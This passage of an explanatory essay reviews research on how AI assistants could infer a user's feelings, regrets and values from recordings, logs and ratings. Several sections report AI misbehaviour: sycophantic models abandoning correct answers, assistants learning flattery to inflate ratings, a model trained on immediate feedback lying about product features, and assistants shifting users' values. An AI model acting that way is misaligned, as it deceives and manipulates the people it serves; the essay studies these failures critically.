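| Say whether an assistant could interrupt | 60% (always "yes") | 67% | 69% |
| Pick the suggestion the wearer would accept | 25% | 56% | 68% |
| Pick the detail the wearer remembered vividly | 25% | 56% | 77% |

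Wang and colleagues conclude that current models struggle to infer internal states. On the recording task, the best model did only two points better than a program that always answered "no". But the human scores are not high either, and they come from small samples. The 79% human score for naming emotions comes from about 28 clips, so it could be off by about 15 percentage points in either direction.

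Comparing the strength of feelings matters most for total utility, which depends on how good or bad each moment was, not just on which emotion it was. People scored only 60% on that task, in a sample of about ten questions. Ranking four moments is also easier than placing each one on a scale with a neutral point.

Adding body signals such as pulse and sweat to the video, gaze and transcript barely changed how well two models named emotions. Kimi K2.5's score fell from 56.6% to 56.2%, and Qwen3-VL-8B's rose from 35.6% to 36.3%. Adding the transcript had improved both scores by about four points. Body signals may still contain useful information, because these were general-purpose models that had not been trained on the recordings. Even so, Ana's fast pulse on the hill would be hard to interpret, since climbing raises the pulse whether or not she is enjoying herself.

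The models all date from before mid-May 2026, and newer ones may well score higher. But better general models would not necessarily know more about a particular user. Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B both gave wrong answers to 411 of the 1,161 questions about suggestions, and in 72% of those cases they chose the same wrong option. They may have been picking what most people would want in that situation. When the researchers gave Kimi K2.5 examples of the wearer's own earlier judgments, its accuracy on questions about interruptions rose from 60% to 68%, on a slightly smaller set of questions, but its accuracy on suggestions hardly changed.

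### Labels from a second viewing

Participants in *EgoIntrospect* labelled their emotions in two stages. During the recording, they sent the experimenter a short message whenever they noticed a strong emotion. Within a week, they returned to the laboratory and watched the whole recording, using the messages to find those moments. They then marked each emotional episode, chose a label, explained the cause and rated the intensity from 1 to 5. They could add episodes they had not reported during the recording, and an experimenter reminded them of ones they might have missed.

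Wang and colleagues say that this combination reduces peak-end effects and other distortions of memory. The messages should help people find the right moment, but participants still chose the label and the intensity days later, after rewatching the events and knowing how they ended. If Ana watched film of her climb after remembering the view from the top, she might label a miserable hour "achievement". A system trained on these labels learns to predict how people later reconstruct their feelings, which may differ from what they felt at the time.

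Most of the day also has no label. The test contains 281 emotional episodes from 15 people, or about 19 each, because participants marked only feelings they noticed. Ana's two neutral hours on the hill would probably get no label. Her assistant would need a value for those hours to calculate a total, but a missing label could mean either that she felt neutral or that she forgot to mark a feeling.

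### Predicting regret before a session starts

In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) collected labels much closer to the event. For a week, 21 Android users, most of them undergraduates, wore an $80 smartwatch. When they closed one of 12 apps, they were prompted on their phone to report how much they regretted the session, how meaningful it had been, and whether they had spent more time on it than they intended. The analysis covered 1,445 social media sessions, with a median length of 1.4 minutes.

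Regret involves comparing what someone did with what they could have done instead, so it is closer to reflective endorsement than to momentary feeling. However, people reflect little when they give a rating just after closing Instagram.

Session length, which a log records exactly, correlated with regret at only .20. The gap between intended and actual time correlated at .48, and in a model that included both, the gap had four times the effect (0.72 against 0.18). A log doesn't usually contain what Ana meant to do when she picked up her phone, so her assistant would have to ask her in order to use the better predictor. However, the comparison may overstate the gap's importance, because people reported it in the same survey as their regret, and someone who regretted a session might decide afterwards that they had meant to stop sooner.

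The researchers then tried to predict, before a session began, whether a person would regret it more than their median session, using only passive data such as screen time, app switching, steps and heart rate. They evaluated the predictions by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen high-regret session a higher risk score than a randomly chosen other session. Random guessing gives an AUC of .5.

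| Data | People whose earlier data the model had | New people |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | .701 | .565 |
| Phone | .732 | .536 |
| Both | .740 | .555 |

For new people, the predictions were little better than guesses. Regretted sessions made up 34% of the total. Suppose an assistant sets its warning threshold to catch half of them. If the risk scores of regretted and other sessions follow bell curves of equal width, an assistant with an AUC of .740 would issue about 29 warnings per 100 sessions, 17 of them justified. With an AUC of .555, it would issue about 45 warnings to catch as many regretted sessions.

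Even .740 probably overstates how well the model would perform in real use. The researchers split each person's sessions at random, so the model could be trained on some of Tuesday's sessions and tested on the rest. Three of the four measurements in the combined model stay the same all day: the previous day's screen time, the previous day's steps and the day of the week. The model may therefore have learned only which days were bad, which an assistant can't know in the morning.

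The average also hides large differences between people. Only five of the 19 people with watch data had an individual score of at least .70 in the combined model. A plain average of individual scores could hardly reach .740 with so few people at that level, so the figure seems to pool everyone's sessions and give more weight to people with more sessions. One participant supplied 17% of all sessions. Adding the watch data raised one person's score from .677 to .791 but lowered another's from .760 to .695.

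Ahmed and colleagues also cite Meegahapola and colleagues' study of 678 people, in which models partly adapted to each person did substantially better than one model for everybody, so Ana's assistant would need labels from her.

### Combining sensors with prompts

Experience sampling could supply those labels. Ana would answer a few prompts a day, and the assistant would match each answer to the sensor readings from the preceding minutes. After learning how the two were related, it could estimate her feelings at times when it hadn't prompted her. The prompts would ask about the present, so her answers would not be reconstructed from memory.

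Some of its errors would be systematic. It might read every climb as stress, for example. The prompts can also correct the average error:

corrected average = average estimate over all moments + average of (rating - estimate) over prompted moments

Suppose the estimates for a month average 1.5, but Ana's ratings at the prompted moments averaged 0.6 lower than the estimates for those moments. The corrected monthly average is 0.9.

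Unfortunately, weak sensors do not save many prompts. If the estimates explain a share r² of the variation in her ratings, then

prompts needed = (1 - r²) × prompts needed without sensors

In the earlier example, 150 prompts were enough to measure a woman's average for the month to within about 0.24 points. If sensors explained a quarter of the variation, 113 prompts would give the same precision. If they explained only 13.5%, as the circumstances in the Mappiness data did, she would still have to answer 130. The formula assumes that the assistant has estimates for far more moments than it has ratings, and that she is equally likely to answer in good and bad moods.

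Sensors could help check the last assumption, because they keep recording when Ana ignores a prompt. If most of the prompts she ignored came when her estimated mood was low, the assistant would have reason to distrust the average of her answers.

Answering frequent surveys is a considerable burden on the user. Participants in the regret study completed roughly ten short surveys a day, which few people would do for years. Users might tolerate a few weeks of frequent prompts followed by occasional checks. The assistant would still need those checks, because a model that fits Ana in spring may no longer fit her after she changes jobs.

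### From screenshots to statements about a person

Systems that infer people's aims usually describe them in sentences, because aims can't be rated on a scale the way mood can. General User Models, which Omar Shaikh and colleagues introduced in 2025, take screenshots as a person types and clicks, and a model turns these into statements about the person's behavior and preferences. When new observations arrive, the system finds related earlier statements and refines them. In a later study, it generated the statement that a participant "uses tomatotimers.com as part of his work session routine". This is easy to check, but it doesn't explain why he uses the timer.

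Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, try to infer the reasons as well. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model describes the screenshots from each day as a list of factual observations.
2. Another model groups observations that conflict or form a pattern, and writes an "insight" about the motive that might explain each group. One observation can support several insights.
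3. The model then groups the insights from different days in the same way, which helps to separate lasting patterns from those of a single day.

A person's records might show them switching between three note-taking apps, spending an hour setting up keyboard shortcuts, and abandoning a half-written outline. Together, these observations suggest that the person enjoys setting up productivity systems more than using them.

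Nine people recorded their screens for at least four days and then rated statements from both systems on a scale from -3 to +3, giving 174 ratings. The insights scored much higher than the General User Models' statements for revealing something important about who the person was (1.17 against -0.37), but lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). Zhao and colleagues describe this as greater depth without a loss of accuracy, because the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = .08). With only nine people, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that there was no loss.

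In a second study, 12 other people rated 140 offers of help with their own tasks. Half came from an agent that used the insights and half from one that knew only the details of the task. For a report on AI and social media, the agent without the insights offered to write an outline. The agent with them had inferred that the user switched to social media when work felt uncertain, so it offered to divide the report into small tasks with planned breaks. People thought the offers based on insights met their underlying needs better (4.60 against 3.84 out of 7), but rated both kinds of offer equally useful in the short term (4.87). Because people were rating proposals, their ratings are partly predictions of how helpful the assistance would be.

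One insight about a participant described the time he spent cooking with friends as a harmful distraction from his research. He agreed that the two competed for his time but didn't see this as a problem. The screenshots could show the conflict, but the judgment about which activity should take priority had to come from another source, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, aim at long-term life goals, which they call strivings. Before their system, Tempo, starts recording, the user answers twelve questions about their roles, routines, sources of stress and priorities. Tempo then works upward through four levels:

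- Operations are single events on the screen, such as browsing search results.
- Actions are sequences of operations with one purpose.
- Activities are recurring patterns of actions with a common motive.
- Strivings are ongoing goals that several activities may serve.

The actions in Sapkota's own data included watching classical music, ordering food, researching health-monitoring services and following election news. Tempo combined them into an activity about managing homesickness, which it linked to a striving to preserve cultural identity and family connections. Users can rewrite, move, merge or remove Tempo's inferences, and later rounds of inference must preserve their changes.

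Fourteen people used Tempo for a week and rated 80% of its strivings as accurate. The figure was 79% both for a version without their answers to twelve questions and for a version that also lacked the four levels. The answers made more difference to whether strivings reflected people's priorities, which participants judged to be true of 87% with the answers and 73% without them. The answers therefore added information about priorities that a week of screenshots had not supplied.

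The four levels improved the set of strivings as a whole. Participants rated whether the set reflected what mattered to them and not just what they happened to do, on a scale from -3 to +3. The simplest version averaged 0.07, the version with levels but no answers averaged 0.79, and the full system averaged 0.57, all closer to neutral than to strong agreement. The answers could also mislead the system, and one participant had to point out, "I am not pivoting to a career as a software engineer."

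### Values in chat histories

In *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) start from messages and expect people to express different values in different relationships. Someone might insist on her own judgment with a colleague but defer to her mother on the same question.

The software splits a chat history into conversations wherever two hours pass without a message. A language model then rates how strongly the user expresses each of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, achievement and benevolence, or reports that there is no evidence. The model also estimates how revealing the conversation is and how clearly it demonstrates each value. These estimates determine how much weight the ratings get in the user's profile for that relationship.

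Eighteen people contributed 79 chat logs. In the first test, the software had to use the value profiles to identify which relationship a conversation came from. The profiles were built without that conversation. The software's odds of being right were twice those of guessing. For someone with four relationships, that would mean being right 40% of the time instead of 25%. It could have succeeded partly because people discuss different topics with different people. Work chats, for example, contain more talk of achievement.

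In a stronger test, the researchers asked participants how their values differed between relationships before showing them any results. The differences the software found matched these answers more often than expected by chance (odds ratio 1.78).

Koo and colleagues do not treat any of a person's profiles as more authentic than the others, which makes it harder to know what an assistant should learn from the profiles. Ana may write to her walking friends about mountains and to her sister about how much she enjoys staying in. An assistant that averaged the two would conclude that she was mildly interested in walking, an attitude she might never have expressed to anyone.

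### When the user's agreement is the test

These studies differ in what they count as a correct inference:

| Study | Standard of correctness | Closest signal |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, on emotions | The wearer's label while watching the recording, up to a week later | Remembered utility |
| Ahmed and colleagues | A rating of regret after each session | A quick form of reflective endorsement |
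| Zhao and colleagues | The user's agreement with a finished statement | The user's view of themselves |
| Sapkota and colleagues | The user's agreement with a finished statement | The user's view of themselves |
| Koo and colleagues | The user's own description, given before seeing the results | The user's view of themselves |

Agreement with a finished statement is the easiest of these standards to meet. People often accept vague descriptions that would fit almost anyone as uniquely true of themselves, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. Sapkota and colleagues raise this risk and report that several participants accepted strivings without checking the evidence because they found the strivings validating.

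Suppose an assistant tells Ana that she loves the outdoors but finds it hard to get started, and she agrees at once. She might have agreed just as readily that she likes to think of herself as an outdoor person but really needs rest at weekends. Her agreement with one description does not rule out the other, even though they support different plans for Saturday.

Researchers could make the test harder by mixing in statements about other participants. If Ana accepted 80% of the statements about herself and 60% of those about another participant, only the 20-point difference would suggest that the system had learned something about her in particular. Both studies instead mainly compared one version of the software with another, using each person's own data. *Value Faces* avoids part of the problem because its participants committed themselves before they saw the output.

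### Predicting what someone does next

Another kind of test checks whether a model can predict users' behavior, rather than what users think of the statements. *EgoIntrospect* includes a small example in which researchers muted the moment when a wearer asked an assistant for something, and models had to pick the real request from four options. The best model was right 65% of the time, compared with 79% for human annotators.

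Screen recordings would allow a much larger test. A researcher could build a model of Ana from three weeks of recordings, then score it on how well it predicted what she did on her computer in a withheld fourth week. This would not require human ratings, and vague flattery would not raise the score.

But most of what people do on a computer is routine, so the score would mainly measure how well the model had learned their routines. Suppose the hidden week contains 1,000 actions, and only ten of them depend on which of two theories about Ana's values is true. A model with the right theory might predict all ten and 90% of the other 990, for a total of 901. A model with the wrong theory might miss all ten but predict 92% of the others, and it would get the higher score, about 911.

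Similarly, in Shah and colleagues' simulations, the version that was better at predicting behavior inferred almost useless rewards. Even perfect predictions wouldn't show which theory of Ana's values is correct, since her usual choice of video fits both.

Prediction is more useful for testing a specific claim. If the assistant thinks Ana stays at home only because getting started takes effort, it should predict that she will usually go for a walk when a friend comes to get her. A benchmark could give extra weight to occasions like this, though someone would first have to identify them and decide what each theory predicts.

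### What the record leaves out

Even 14 hours of video a day would not record Ana's thoughts. In interviews for the regret study, people said they most often regretted sessions when they were avoiding something they had to do. They knew at the time that they were avoiding it, and felt regret from the start. A phone log can show that someone opened Instagram straight after a work app, but this was a poor substitute for knowing they were avoiding work. Regret was slightly higher after work apps, by an estimated 0.18 points, but the 95% interval ran from -0.09 to 0.42.

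Records also omit options that a person never considered. If nobody has ever suggested sea swimming to Ana, its absence from her log is not evidence that she dislikes it. Eye tracking could reveal some of the options she noticed, but not those that never occurred to her. In *EgoIntrospect*, Kimi K2.5 identified which moments the wearer wanted to record with 64% accuracy when a marker showed where they were looking, and 44% without it. But people also look at many things they don't want, and the same marker slightly reduced accuracy when models had to identify which object the wearer wanted to photograph.

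Other gaps are deliberate. Tempo deletes screenshots that contain details such as card numbers or health record identifiers, and its users can pause recording or exclude whole apps. These protections are necessary, but the missing hours are unlikely to be a random sample. People have the most reason to pause recording during a medical appointment, a family argument or a conversation with a therapist. If Ana's log contains 40 hours of work a week and none of the five hours she spends with her father, a system that ranked her aims by their share of the log would infer that she cared only about her career.

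Sapkota and colleagues found a milder version of this. Participants described relationships, health and other parts of life away from the computer as central to their goals, but little of this appeared in the recordings, and the strivings skewed toward work. The researchers did not measure how much their privacy filters removed.

Some people also changed what they did because they knew Tempo was recording. One worked harder than usual, another suppressed distractions, and a third blocked WhatsApp. A log from such a week may reflect how they would like to behave, which could be useful evidence if the assistant knew they were performing. A few participants said they became less aware of the recording as the week went on.

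An assistant can handle some of these gaps more carefully. It should treat a muted hour as missing data, not as an hour in which nothing important happened. It could also ask Ana which parts of her life she usually leaves out, without asking what happened in them.

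## How acting on a signal changes it

Until now, Ana's assistant has only observed her. Once it starts planning her weekends, its decisions help produce the next year's log, and a signal that used to reflect her values may stop doing so. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once someone makes it a target.

### How a useful rating becomes misleading

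Suppose Ana rates each of her assistant's suggestions, and her rating has two parts:

rating = value to Ana + superficial appeal

At first the two parts are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the assistant picks the highest-rated of 100 suggestions, that suggestion will on average score about 3.5 points above a typical one and be worth about 1.8 points more to Ana. Following the rating therefore helps her, although the rating overstates the gain.

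The assistant then learns which wording, timing and flattery she responds to. The standard deviation of appeal rises to 3, while that of value stays at 1. The best-rated of 100 suggestions now scores about 7.9 points above a typical one, more than double the earlier margin, but is worth only 0.8 points more, less than half the earlier benefit. More ratings of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because they would all include the extra appeal.

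In this example, Ana's values stay the same. An assistant might also change what she values, and then it is no longer clear what to compare her ratings with.

### What each signal rewards

Each signal is prone to a different distortion when an assistant acts on it. Some of these distortions have appeared in experiments or on existing platforms, but most are still predictions about personal assistants.

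| Signal the assistant maximizes | Likely distortion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary affect | Easy comfort | Only predicted |
| Remembered utility | Staged peaks and endings | Observed when doctors changed the end of a procedure; predicted for assistants |
| Choices | Options that are hard to resist | Partly observed in a social media feed; predicted for personal assistants |
| Reflective endorsement | Persuasion | Related deception observed in simulated shopping advice; predicted for considered endorsement |

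An assistant that maximized momentary affect would choose the video for Ana, or perhaps drive her to the top of the hill. The drive would spare her the miserable first hour, but the view might not feel like +5 if she hadn't climbed to it. After a year of comfortable Saturdays, her log would also contain little evidence of what she gets from difficult ones.

To maximize remembered utility, the assistant could end every outing with Ana's favorite dessert and ask for a rating while she was eating it. The colonoscopy trial suggests this could work, since patients remembered less pain when doctors added a milder ending. Ana's ratings would then depend more on the dessert than on how she had spent the afternoon.

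Choices can become an unreliable signal even if the assistant doesn't try to tempt anyone. If having a video ready every Saturday raises Ana's log-odds of choosing video from 1.39 to 2.39, she will choose it 92% of the time instead of 80%. To allow for its own influence, the assistant could prepare nothing on a random selection of Saturdays and learn only from those, although habits from the other Saturdays might still affect her choices.

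An assistant can influence Ana's endorsement, even though endorsement seems safer because she has to think before she gives it. The assistant can raise her rate of approval either by making better plans or by arguing for the ones it has already made. For example, it might remind her how tired she has been just before asking whether she approves of a weekend on the sofa.

### Immediate approval and later judgment

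Developers often train assistants on what people think of a reply just after reading it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes BITE, a browser extension built to test whether those opinions last. BITE prompted people to rate chatbot conversations on nine topics, including travel, shopping and homework. It prompted them again if they later opened an email on the same topic that shared enough words with the conversation.

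Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, of which 71 received both ratings, an average of 44 hours apart.

| What people rated | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 8 | 32 | .045 |
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | above .1 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | above .1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | .068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | .083 |

All five measures moved in an unfavorable direction, but only the change in trust was statistically significant. This is weak evidence, because five independent tests would have a 23% chance of producing at least one p-value below .05 even if nothing had changed. Homework made up 69% of the captured conversations, so the results may not apply to advice about how to live. The second rating also required a matching email, which many decisions never produce.

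The repeated questions may have made people more critical. One participant said the surveys had made them more aware that the chatbot tended to affirm whatever they said. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot separate better judgment from hindsight bias.

The interviews at least show how a later judgment can be better informed. One participant confidently passed ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy on to colleagues, then learned that the policy had been repealed. A rating given at the time of the conversation could not have reflected that discovery.

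A much larger study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), examined user feedback on Anthropic's assistant Claude. It used language models to look for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could lead users to hold false beliefs, adopt value judgments that are not their own, or act against their values. In a sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

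Some users sent a message that Claude had drafted, often to a partner or relative, and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Conversations that showed users acting against their values in this way had a below-average share of thumbs-up ratings, while those in which users had adopted false beliefs had an above-average share. Most of the users with false beliefs still held them, so they had no reason to regret them. Asking for ratings later would therefore help only if users discovered the mistake in the meantime.

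Both outcomes were rare in a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, where the researchers found signs of regretted actions in 0.018% and of adopted false beliefs in 0.048%. The true rates are probably higher, because they could detect regret only if the user returned to the same conversation to express it. The ratings also don't show how the same users would have rated a different reply.

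Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a preference model, which predicts what replies people will prefer, would favor disempowering ones. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such replies and had the model choose among up to 32 answers to each. Its choices barely changed the rate of disempowering replies. This is some evidence against the prediction that training for approval makes the problem worse. However, the model had been trained to favor honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. An assistant that learned only from Ana's thumbs-up ratings would not have that protection.

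### How people rate an assistant that disagrees

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, examined sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with and flatter their users. They compared four versions of one language model. An "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, two others were instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the baseline had no special instructions. In a benchmark test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions. In a separate study, 200 people each discussed three policy topics with one version.

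| Version | Correct answers after repeated challenges |
|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% |
| Baseline | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% |

The objective version was the most accurate but the least popular. People gave it an average satisfaction rating of 3.76 out of 5, against 4.41 for the baseline, and found it less respectful than the other three versions. They also rated it lower for trust than the baseline, 3.73 against 4.26, even though it was much better at sticking to correct answers.

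Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the baseline, which already agreed with users often. Training for approval might therefore discourage independence without making an assistant as sycophantic as the stronger version.

The objective version may have been unpopular because of its tone rather than its disagreement, since the instructions changed both. The researchers measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so they did not show that people prefer wrong answers. In a second study, 198 people used the four versions for feedback on emails they had written, and the researchers detected no difference in the quality of the final emails. They did not ask people in either study for another judgment days later, so we don't know whether the objective version would have gained approval with time.

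### Conversations that change later choices

An assistant can also change what people want from it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then assigned each person an AI or human partner at random. After a five-minute text conversation, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI in future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

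This gap seems to show that AI conversations are highly persuasive, but the choices people made beforehand suggest otherwise:

| Partner | Chose AI beforehand | Chose AI afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (529 people) | 67.7% | 70.1% | +2.4 points |
| Human (415 people) | 62.2% | 45.5% | -16.7 points |

Most of the gap came from people who became more willing to talk to a human after talking to one. The comparison is rough, because the first choice was about the experience they had just recalled and the second was about a future one. It still suggests that if Ana's assistant is always the first to offer sympathy, she may miss conversations that would have made her more willing to confide in people.

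Shi and colleagues also report a longer study, conducted with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The share who would choose to discuss personal issues with AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both).

The change in people's preference for AI depended on what they talked about. The researchers randomly assigned people to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. Preference for AI rose by 11.6 points in the personal group and 9.5 points in the free-choice group, but fell by 1.2 points in the impersonal group. The effect remained after the researchers adjusted for the groups' different starting levels. The study measured stated preferences rather than whom people turned to, and the final analysis included fewer than half of the 2,539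 people who enrolled.

A change of this kind can be harmless. In the five-minute experiments, people who had wanted a human partner but got an AI found it more supportive than they had expected, which gave them a good reason to change their minds. But if Ana confided in her assistant more each month, her log would show the increase without showing whether she had discovered a useful source of support or was drifting away from her friends.

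### Which version of the person counts?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, formalize the problem. They replace the single fixed reward function in the usual model of an AI system's task with a family of reward functions, one for each state of mind a person could be in. A state of mind includes the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change it.

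The designer must then decide whose reward function to use. If θₜ is the person's state of mind at step t, two obvious choices are

real-time objective = Σ R(θₜ, step t)

initial objective = Σ R(θ₀, step t)

The real-time objective scores each step by the person's values at that moment, while the initial objective uses their values at the start.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difference with Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some anyway, he becomes a believer and wants more. By his original values, the first exposure is worth -100. By his new values, each later exposure is worth +100. Under the real-time objective, three exposures total

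-100 + 100 + 100 = 100

so it pays to convert him. The initial objective would leave him alone. But if Bob were already a believer when the system met him, the initial objective would keep him one by continuing to show him conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

The numbers that describe Bob's change in values could also describe someone who hates the idea of hill walking, goes once because a friend insists, and loves it from then on. Most people would welcome that change, even if they think Bob's original values should count and his new ones should not. Because the mathematics is identical in both cases, distinguishing a good influence from a bad one requires something outside it.

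Judging an assistant by the person's final values is also a problem, because it can reward the assistant for changing those values. In another example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up content with her diet and approves of what the assistant did, although it would have horrified her at the start.

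The paper compares eight possible objectives and finds flaws in all of them. Some reward undesirable influence, while others are so restrictive that doing nothing is often the best action. Making the system plan less far ahead removes some incentives to influence people but can create others. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without solving this problem.

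A dated log would at least preserve evidence of what Ana valued before the assistant began to influence her. The assistant could compare her current wishes with those from two years earlier and ask her about large differences. It should not simply enforce the old wishes, since people are entitled to change.

### Showing people their own record

One earlier suggestion was to show Ana both afternoons hour by hour before asking which she would rather repeat. That might correct her memory, but it could also distort it.

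In *Pixel Memories*, Elagroudy, Rzayev and colleagues (2025) tested daily life-log summaries on 11 people for a month. Each person wore a camera that took a photo every 30 seconds. Software turned each day's photos into a time-lapse of under a minute, which participants watched the next day in some parts of the study but not in others. In weekly sessions, they recalled as many events as they could, said when each had happened, and found a matching photo so the software could check the time.

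The analysis covered 737 events. Watching the summaries had no measurable effect on how many events people recalled, how accurately they dated them or how confident they were. Nor did it make them forget events that the summaries left out. But the evidence for these conclusions is weak. For the number of events recalled, the data were only about 2.5 times as likely if the summaries had no effect as if they had one. For dating accuracy, the ratio was 1.7.

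People also overestimated their own accuracy in 75% of cases, and they did not get better at judging it over the month. So an assistant should not treat Ana's confidence about a past Saturday as proof that she remembers it correctly.

The study did not measure how people had felt or how they evaluated each day, so it does not show whether summaries change remembered utility. They might, because the software chose photos partly for faces, detail and good lighting. A summary of Ana's walk made this way might include her friends at the sunny summit and leave out the gloomy climb. If she watched it before rating the walk, her rating might partly reflect how the software selected photos.

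Gaps in a record can also undermine accurate memories. Elagroudy and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which eyewitnesses changed true testimony after finding no supporting photos in their life-logs. Before an assistant shows Ana her record, it should save her first account of the day. When it shows her the record, it should point out what the camera missed.

### Training on simulated hindsight

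If immediate approval is unreliable, developers could ask for feedback after people have seen the outcome. But waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people suffer from bad advice to collect better ratings is hard to justify. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), therefore propose simulating the outcome.

The method has four steps:

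1. The assistant gives advice to a real or simulated user.
2. The user makes a decision, such as which television to buy.
3. A separate simulation works out what happens next, such as whether the television has the features the user needs.
4. The user or another evaluator rates the advice after seeing this outcome, and the assistant learns from the rating.

Someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how well it will work, and the assistant can influence that prediction. Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on sale has it. Buying a suitable one would be worth 0.8, buying an unsuitable one -1 and buying nothing 0. If the assistant lies and the shopper is 90% sure that the television is suitable, the purchase seems to be worth

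0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (-1) = 0.62

If the assistant tells the truth, the shopper buys nothing, which is worth 0. Immediate feedback therefore rewards the lie. With hindsight, the shopper sees that the television lacks 8K and values the purchase at -1, so honesty scores higher. The simulation may contain mistakes, but the assistant can't benefit from causing them as long as its sales talk doesn't affect the simulation.

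Liang and colleagues tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. The assistant could see each option's features, but the user had to ask about them. When the researchers trained a small language model on immediate feedback in the shopping task, satisfaction rose steadily while the benefit to users fell below zero. The model learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With simulated hindsight, satisfaction and benefit rose together, and the model told users when nothing on sale met their needs.

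The effects extended beyond shopping. On separate tests of truthfulness, the model trained on immediate feedback did worse than both the original model and the model trained with hindsight. In a study with people, the hindsight method also improved participants' satisfaction and the objective quality of their decisions.

During training, however, another language model played the user and provided the feedback. The tasks were also unusually easy to score, because they involved checkable facts such as whether a television has 8K resolution. Nobody can look up whether Ana's Saturday was well spent, so a simulation would have to predict how she would feel during the walk, how she would remember it and whether it would affect the rest of her week. Errors in any of these predictions could teach the assistant the wrong lesson.

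Simulated hindsight also does not solve the problem of changing values. It can expose a false claim about a television, but Alice would still approve of her assistant after seeing the outcome, because the assistant had changed the standard she used to judge the outcome. A designer could instead show the simulated outcome to Alice as she was at the start, but that would bring back the risk of lock-in.

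## Which signal an assistant should defer to

Even with perfect measurements of Ana's feelings and plans, her assistant would have to choose between them. Her feelings hour by hour favor the video, while her plans on Friday favor the walk. Which signal the assistant should defer to is an ethical question, and there are serious arguments for each.

### Momentary affect

The case for momentary affect runs as follows:

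1. How good a life is for the person living it depends on how its moments feel.
2. Memory miscounts those moments, mainly because it neglects duration.
3. An assistant should therefore go by how moments feel at the time, and choose whatever adds up to the most.

Kahneman illustrated the second premise in a 2010 talk. As Read recounts it, a man was listening to a superb recording of a symphony when there was a terrible screech at the very end, which he said ruined the entire experience. Kahneman disagreed, saying the screech had ruined the man's memory of the music, but he had already enjoyed nearly all of it.

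Critics mostly attack the first premise. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, and argued that many of us would refuse to plug in because we want to do things, not just feel as if we had. People also care about others, and Read doubts that we would judge a martyr's sacrifice or a profiteer's gains by how it felt to the person. In 2010 the economist Andreas Knabe and colleagues found that unemployed people were much less satisfied with their lives than employed people, but felt about as good over a whole day because they spent less time working, which was unpleasant. An assistant that only added up feelings would therefore have little reason to help its user find a job.

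Defenders can give up the general claim and keep a narrower one. If two dentists do equally good work and one hurts less, the gentler dentist is better, because the choice doesn't affect truth, achievement or other people's welfare. Kahneman and colleagues had this kind of case in mind when they required a separate value judgment before anyone applied their theory. The narrower claim is hard to dispute, but an assistant would still have to recognize which cases it covers. Ana's walk, for example, might be entertainment, exercise or a promise she made to herself.

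### Remembered utility and Kahneman's change of view

The argument for deferring to memory starts from the observation that people plan holidays partly for the memories and judge how things have gone by looking back. If an assistant exists to serve its user's own aims, and those aims concern how life will look in retrospect, it should defer to the user's retrospective evaluations.

Kahneman came to accept much of this argument, even though it undercut his own theory. The 1997 paper treated remembered utility as a biased guide to total utility. By 2011, in an interview for Sam Harris' *Thinking about Thinking*, he said he had once believed that only experienced happiness mattered and that life satisfaction was a fallible estimate of it, but now found this view untenable. Conversable Economist's *Daniel Kahneman: People don't want to be happy* (2019) quotes his 2018 remark to the newspaper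 *Haaretz* that "people don't want to be happy the way I've defined the term". He said they wanted to be satisfied with their lives. In a live interview that November for Conversations with Tyler (2018), he said that moments are gone in an instant while memory is "the only thing we get to keep", and he named people's preference for satisfaction as one of his reasons for leaving happiness research.

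In 2022 Kahneman said that he had given up on happiness as the solution without adopting life satisfaction in its place, and that the problem had left him baffled. He also limited his claim to long-term decisions and accepted that people want good experiences in the short term. In his research, life satisfaction went mainly with conventional success, including income, while day-to-day happiness depended mostly on being with people one likes. An assistant that aimed for life satisfaction might therefore urge its user to take a better-paid job in another city, while one that aimed for day-to-day happiness might suggest staying near friends.

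Life satisfaction is a judgment about a whole life, which also makes it different from remembered utility. Kahneman's later view therefore does not support ranking Ana's afternoons by the star ratings she gives them.

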